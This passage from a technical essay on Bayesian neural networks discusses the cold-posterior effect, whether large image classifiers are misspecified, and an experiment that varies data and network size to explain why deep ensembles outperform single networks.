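Zhang also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different model. For c = 2, a network that gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 becomes one that gives them 0.94 and 0.06. The new prior favours networks that make confident predictions on the training images, whether or not those predictions are right. This suggests that the usual Bayesian neural networks assume too much noise in the labels. However, the equivalence applies only to the distribution over weights. Predictions still average the original probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2 in this example,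 so they differ from the new model's Bayesian predictions.

### Are classifiers misspecified?

In the theory, classifiers are misspecified when no single network gives the true probabilities. Neither explanation of the cold-posterior effect shows this. A poor prior can give too little weight to a good network in a well-specified class, and the remedy is then to find that network rather than to mix bad ones. On Aitchison's account, the error is in how much weight each label gets. Curated labels are nearly certain, but a large classifier can usually express near-certainty by scaling up its outputs, so the class need not be misspecified.

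Morningstar and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since mixing helped much less in their classification tests than in regression. Plain deep ensembles also fit the pattern, because each member is trained to fit the data closely, as it would be at a very low temperature, and the spread comes from members reaching different solutions.

A small classifier can be misspecified, and so can a large one whose design rules out the right answer. The evidence on large image networks suggests only that an ensemble's gain need not come from misspecification.

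### Varying data and network size together

An experiment that changes only the amount of data could mislead, because the ensemble's advantage could grow with more data even if the model is correct and there are enough examples. Under the formula for random features, a member's variance is proportional to 1/(D − n − 1), where D is the number of features and n the number of examples, multiplied by factors that depend on the data. With 200 features, going from 50 to 150 examples roughly triples the first factor, because the members come closer to the point where they can only just fit the data. An experiment that changes only the network size can't show whether the remaining gain would vanish with more data.

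Each existing study covers part of what is needed. Wang and Wang varied the width and the number of members but not the amount of data. Dern and colleagues varied the width of their trained networks on one training set. Zhang varied the amount of data and the size of the network in separate tests, but used Bayesian posteriors rather than plain ensembles.

An experiment to separate these explanations would train networks of many sizes on training sets of many sizes, on both sides of the interpolation threshold. For each training set, it would compare the best ensemble with the best single network of any size, choosing both on validation data. The ensemble and the single network would each need their own stopping time and weight decay, since Fredsgaard and Schmidt showed that the best settings for a single network can be wrong for an ensemble. If one larger network matches the ensemble on every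 training set, the gain came from using networks that were too small. If the ensemble stays ahead on small training sets but not on large ones, the gain came from having too little data. If it stays ahead when both the networks and the training sets are large, either the model is wrong or training keeps ending in different, imperfect solutions.

Artificial data could separate those last two possibilities. If a known network generates the labels and the trained networks are large enough to copy it, the model class contains the truth, so any lasting gain must come from imperfect training. In the two-curve regression task, no network in the class can express the data, however large it is. Masegosa's theory predicts a lasting gain there, and the size of that gain can be checked against the best possible mixture because the true distribution is known.
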